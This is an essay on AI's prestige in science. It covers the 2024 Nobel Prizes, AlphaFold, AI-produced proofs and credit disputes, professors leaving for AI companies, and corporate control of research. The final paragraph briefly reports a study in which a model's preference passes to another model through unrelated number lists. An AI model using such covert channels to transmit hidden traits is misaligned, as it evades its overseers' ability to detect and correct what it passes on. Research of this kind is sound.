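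Although individual scientists gain from using AI, science as a whole may suffer. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the same number of other papers, and papers citing them were less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues found that scientists adopted AI mainly in topics with plenty of data, and that a topic's popularity or priority for funders made little difference. These adoption patterns also count against a pure prestige effect.

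These figures all concern what AI methods do for natural scientists. When people say that AI has gained authority over other sciences, they usually mean something closer to a biologist listening to a machine learning researcher because of that researcher's reputation, and the figures don't show that this happens.

### The 2024 Nobel Prizes

In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. Half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The other half went to the biochemist David Baker for designing new proteins.

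Hopfield is a physicist, and his 1982 network borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each unit i has a state s(i) of either +1 or −1, like an atom that points up or down, and w(i,j) is the strength of the connection between units i and j. The whole network then has an energy

E = −½ Σ w(i,j) s(i) s(j).

Hopfield chose the network's connections so that each memory was a state of low energy, E. Given a damaged picture, the network flips one unit at a time whenever the flip lowers E, and tends to settle into the original. Hinton and his colleagues then built a network whose states occur with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), the formula physicists use for a material at temperature T. This let the network learn patterns from examples.

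Many physicists were surprised by the prize. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote online that he found it hard to see a discovery in physics, and suspected that hype about AI had influenced the Nobel committee. Sabine Hossenfelder told *Nature* that the work belonged to computer science, but Matt Strassler, another physicist, said in the same article that it combined several disciplines and belonged to all of them. Hinton told the *New York Times* that a prize for computer science would have suited the work better, if there were one.

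Prestige moved both ways when people who built AI received the highest honor in physics, so the prize was only partly a reversal. The physics in their early work was real, and researchers had brought techniques from physics into AI decades earlier. But modern language models owe more to another training method, which Hinton helped to popularize and which borrows much less from physics. If the committee was partly responding to the success of those models, AI's standing helped Hinton and Hopfield win. The prize's reputation also gave Hinton more authority with the public, because journalists could call him a Nobel laureate when he warned about extinction.

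Biologists had a better reason to accept AlphaFold, which was its performance in a contest called CASP. Every two years, the organizers give teams the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical prediction scored about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements. DeepMind's fame could not have helped it predict an unpublished structure. The field had set a test that any newcomer could take, as Bourdieu would expect of an autonomous science. Jumper had also trained in physics and theoretical chemistry.

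The AlphaFold team did not stay in biology after its success there. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, summarizes a Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors over the previous year, and that almost a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. Jumper worked for a time on a team building AI for writing software, then joined Anthropic. Google replied that its science teams had broadened their work without changing direction. Still, Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, apparently became more valuable to AI companies as a builder of general models than as a specialist in proteins.

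### AI companies in biology and medicine

The leaders of AI companies have since made much larger claims about biology. Hassabis said on *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to end disease within about ten years. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and Amodei trained in biophysics, so neither is a complete outsider. But AlphaFold is evidence that AI can predict protein structures, and most of the work of curing a disease isn't structure prediction.

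Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a widely read blog on drug discovery, objected soon after AlphaFold appeared that drug companies fail because they chose the wrong protein to target or because the drug harms patients, and seldom because they don't know a protein's shape. They often learn of these problems only in clinical trials, where roughly nine in ten candidates fail.

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four to find the molecule and eight to test it. Finding the molecule ten times faster reduces the total to 8.4 years, a saving of only 30%. If nine in ten candidates still fail, a company also has to pay for ten sets of trials, on average, to get one drug.

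Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. This is a good reply if AI can find much better drugs. AlphaFold doesn't show that it can, because choosing the right target requires knowledge of how whole bodies go wrong, and biologists have no equivalent of CASP for that.

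Drug companies have treated these claims with interest and caution. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis founded, signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to about $3 billion. The two companies paid $82.5 million upfront, less than 3% of the maximum, and the rest depends on results. DeepMind's reputation and record presumably helped win the contracts, but the terms limit how much the partners lose if that reputation proves misleading.

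### Who gets credit for a machine's proof?

During 2026, AI systems began to settle famous problems in mathematics and physics, which raised the question of who gains the scientific capital. A model can't hold a chair or apply for a grant, so somebody else receives the recognition for what it proves. The company that owns the model is best placed to claim it.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, where the equations stop making sense, in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem under the direction of the company's mathematicians. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* points out that two human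 researchers were working on it at the same time. The announcement led to questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider worry about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Researchers who fear losing credit may keep their best ideas away from the tools or from the companies' employees.

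A second dispute followed in October. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced several results together, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logical puzzles take to solve. OpenAI also announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Theories of this type describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used them successfully for decades without a proof that the mathematics defines a consistent theory in four dimensions. Proving existence is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half concerns the lowest possible mass in the theory.

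OpenAI first showed the proof to a committee of five outside experts. Its chair, David Gross, had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the same force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. Nine mathematicians objected that only these five had been able to read the proof, and called on OpenAI to publish it immediately. They saw "no scientific reason" to wait (Lausson, 2026, *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*).

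The committee defended itself in a statement on November 25, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). A computer had already confirmed that each step of the proof was valid, but it was hard to decide "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. It thought these problems justified a short delay, but agreed that the physics community should set the policy. It released the remaining material immediately.

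OpenAI needed respected physicists to confirm what the proof meant, because its name alone did not give it authority in physics. Those physicists looked closely enough to find a weakness in the theorem. By this measure, a reputation in AI still loses much of its value in mathematical physics. The mathematicians who complained also got most of what they asked for within a month.

The credit problem is more worrying for the people whose work the model used. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had solved the problem, and few readers will learn whose earlier work the solution relied on. This resembles the Matthew effect, with a company in place of the eminent scientist. Bourdieu thought priority disputes were partly about which kind of contribution counts as the discovery, and here the answer affects careers. OpenAI mainly needs customers and investors to notice the result, but a mathematician who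 spent twenty years on part of the construction needs citations to win grants and train students.

Some physicists have come to respect AI by using it. The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger was unimpressed by early versions of ChatGPT. When a former student left a promising academic career for OpenAI, Strominger told him that physics needed him more. Strominger later agreed to try a more capable system, and he and his colleagues used it to make what the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) calls a significant discovery. His opinion seems to have changed because the system was useful, as we would expect if skill carried over between fields, though his former student's recommendation may have made him more willing to try it.

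### Professors who leave for AI companies

Many academics now treat a job at an AI company as an obvious next step. The ifanr article credits the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati with a joke that "I'm joining Anthropic" has become a meme in universities. It also cites The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at just four AI companies. They are a small share of the thousands of professors in the relevant fields, but they probably include some of the best known.

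Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) provide much better data in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked publication records to US employment records to follow about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI and closely related topics than in any other field. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, not just technology companies.

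The share of AI researchers leaving universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Around 70% of those who left were still outside universities five years later. After 2017, when researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models, young researchers became much more likely to join large, established firms, but no more likely to join smaller or newer ones.

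Pay changed even more. The table shows annual earnings at the threshold of the best-paid 1%, in 2015 dollars.

| Employer | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The gap between the two grew from about $0.3 million to $1.5 million. These data end before ChatGPT, so they can't show what has happened since. 張

*美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026) summarizes a report by the technology publication The Information that departures of US professors for AI companies accelerated this year. In July alone, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic.

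AI companies have also hired people who don't build AI. Tiku reports that between May and July 2026, Google hired the economist Alexander Imas, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. All three had studied the economic effects of AI and are on leave from their universities. Ben Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at Illinois who works on decision theory, decided to leave his post for Anthropic. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) has an exclamation mark in its title, which suggests that philosophers still found the move surprising.

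### Pay, computing power or prestige?

None of these departures proves that AI companies have more prestige than universities, because they also offer more money and more computers. A researcher's preference for a company can be written as

V = aΔW + bΔK + cΔP,

where ΔW, ΔK and ΔP are the company's advantages in pay, computing power and prestige, and a, b and c are how much the researcher cares about each. The researcher moves if V is positive. Prestige could even favor the university, making ΔP negative, and the researcher would still leave if the other two advantages were large enough. All three have probably changed since 2012, so the rise in departures can't show which one mattered.

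People who have moved, or watched colleagues move, mostly talk about resources. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that anyone with access to industry's equipment would find it very hard to return to a university and work with poorly equipped graduate students. He expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. Even Chandar and Frazier (2026), who chose to remain in universities, write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the companies' employees use models months ahead of anything the public can see.

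Shunyu Yao, who left a postdoctoral post in physics at Berkeley for Anthropic in 2024, gave different reasons in *My infant year as an AI researcher*. He wrote that he wanted a field with more opportunities for young people. Theoretical physics had gone many years without enough new experiments, so it was hard to judge objectively which work was important. AI reminded him of the study of heat in the seventeenth century, when nobody knew what heat was but careful experiments still revealed useful laws. His account is close to Hagstrom's and Braun's explanations of why scientists change fields, and prestige has little part in it. But few people would admit to moving for prestige or money, and some may not know how much either influenced them.

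Most economists and philosophers need far less computing power than machine learning researchers, so their moves to AI companies suggest that computing power is not the whole explanation. Prestige is another possible explanation, but the companies can also offer economists higher pay and data on how millions of people use AI.

If researchers value an employer's prestige, the employer should be able to pay them less. The economist Scott Stern found something similar in 2004, when he compared job offers to the same biologists and found that firms that let scientists do and publish their own research tended to offer lower wages. The extra pay needed to attract people to AI companies has grown enormously, whereas it might have shrunk if those companies had simply become more prestigious than universities. This evidence is not decisive, because companies also bid against one another, and a researcher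 who would have come for $400,000 may receive $2 million because a rival offered it.

Many professors also keep their university posts. In the years before ChatGPT, companies often let established academics hold both jobs, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Taking leave is a sensible precaution for anyone unsure about a new job, but it also preserves the title of professor. That title is useful to the company because a university's name apparently still has some value that a company's does not. In July, Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while working for Anthropic, and the company said he was serving as an independent expert.

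Academic recognition also helps researchers get jobs in industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) gives one of the clearer measurements of this effect. It compares researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. If the two groups were equally able, the difference came from the recognition itself or from the attention that publication brought.

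There is a little evidence that the companies' names now carry authority of their own. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Tiku that a friend in Congress had said lawmakers prefer experts with some connection to industry. This is second-hand, and lawmakers may prefer these experts for their knowledge of what the newest systems can do. A survey could measure prestige directly by asking researchers to choose between imaginary jobs that vary at random in the employer's name, pay and computing power. If half of them chose a university that paid $200,000 over a company that offered the same computers and $260,000, the university's advantages would be worth about $60,000 a year to the typical researcher. The jobs would also need to offer the same freedom to publish, or the survey would measure the value of that freedom as well.

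### Autonomy inside AI companies

Even if professors leave for money, their departure changes who controls the field. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. In the three years after each move, those who went to industry wrote on average 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, while their earnings rose by 63% relative to the others. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce published output by about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year.

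The mutual checking that Bourdieu relied on breaks down when researchers don't publish. One reason Yao gave for wanting experience at more than one company was that researchers no longer write papers about the most important work. Someone who spends five years on such work may be outstanding, but only their colleagues and managers know it. Recognition from rivals is then harder to earn, and the authority that comes with a position matters more.

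The companies also influence which results reach the public. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies. Casper worries that the prospect of a job can restrict research before anyone is hired, since most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic. He has announced that he will never work for a large technology company. Jack Clark of Anthropic says that the company's research produces better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Anthropic has published a good deal about how people use its models, but it decides which data to release.

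Corporate laboratories have sometimes given their scientists a lot of independence. Researchers at Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T, published widely and did work that won several Nobel Prizes. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of that time, so it had less to lose by sharing discoveries than companies competing with one another. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) makes a related case for strong institutions over expensive individuals, citing DeepMind's work on AlphaFold as an institutional success. The AlphaFold team later broke up, which suggests that such an institution is vulnerable when its owner's priorities change.

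How much a company's interests matter depends on whether outsiders can check its results. If OpenAI publishes a formal proof, anyone with a computer can verify it, though the company's interests can still affect who reads it first and who gets the credit. A study of whether AI destroys jobs is harder to check, because the company that benefits from a reassuring answer may also own the best data.

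Alignment research has the same difficulty. A fellow at Anthropic may receive a salary and computing power from the company, study its models and publish on its research blog. Some of this work is easy to check. For example, Anthropic's fellows found that a model with a preference for owls can pass it on to a second model through lists of numbers unrelated to owls, but only if both started from the same base model. Other researchers can test this on open models, but they can't test a claim that an unreleased model is safe, so they have to rely much more on the company's reputation when judging that claim.
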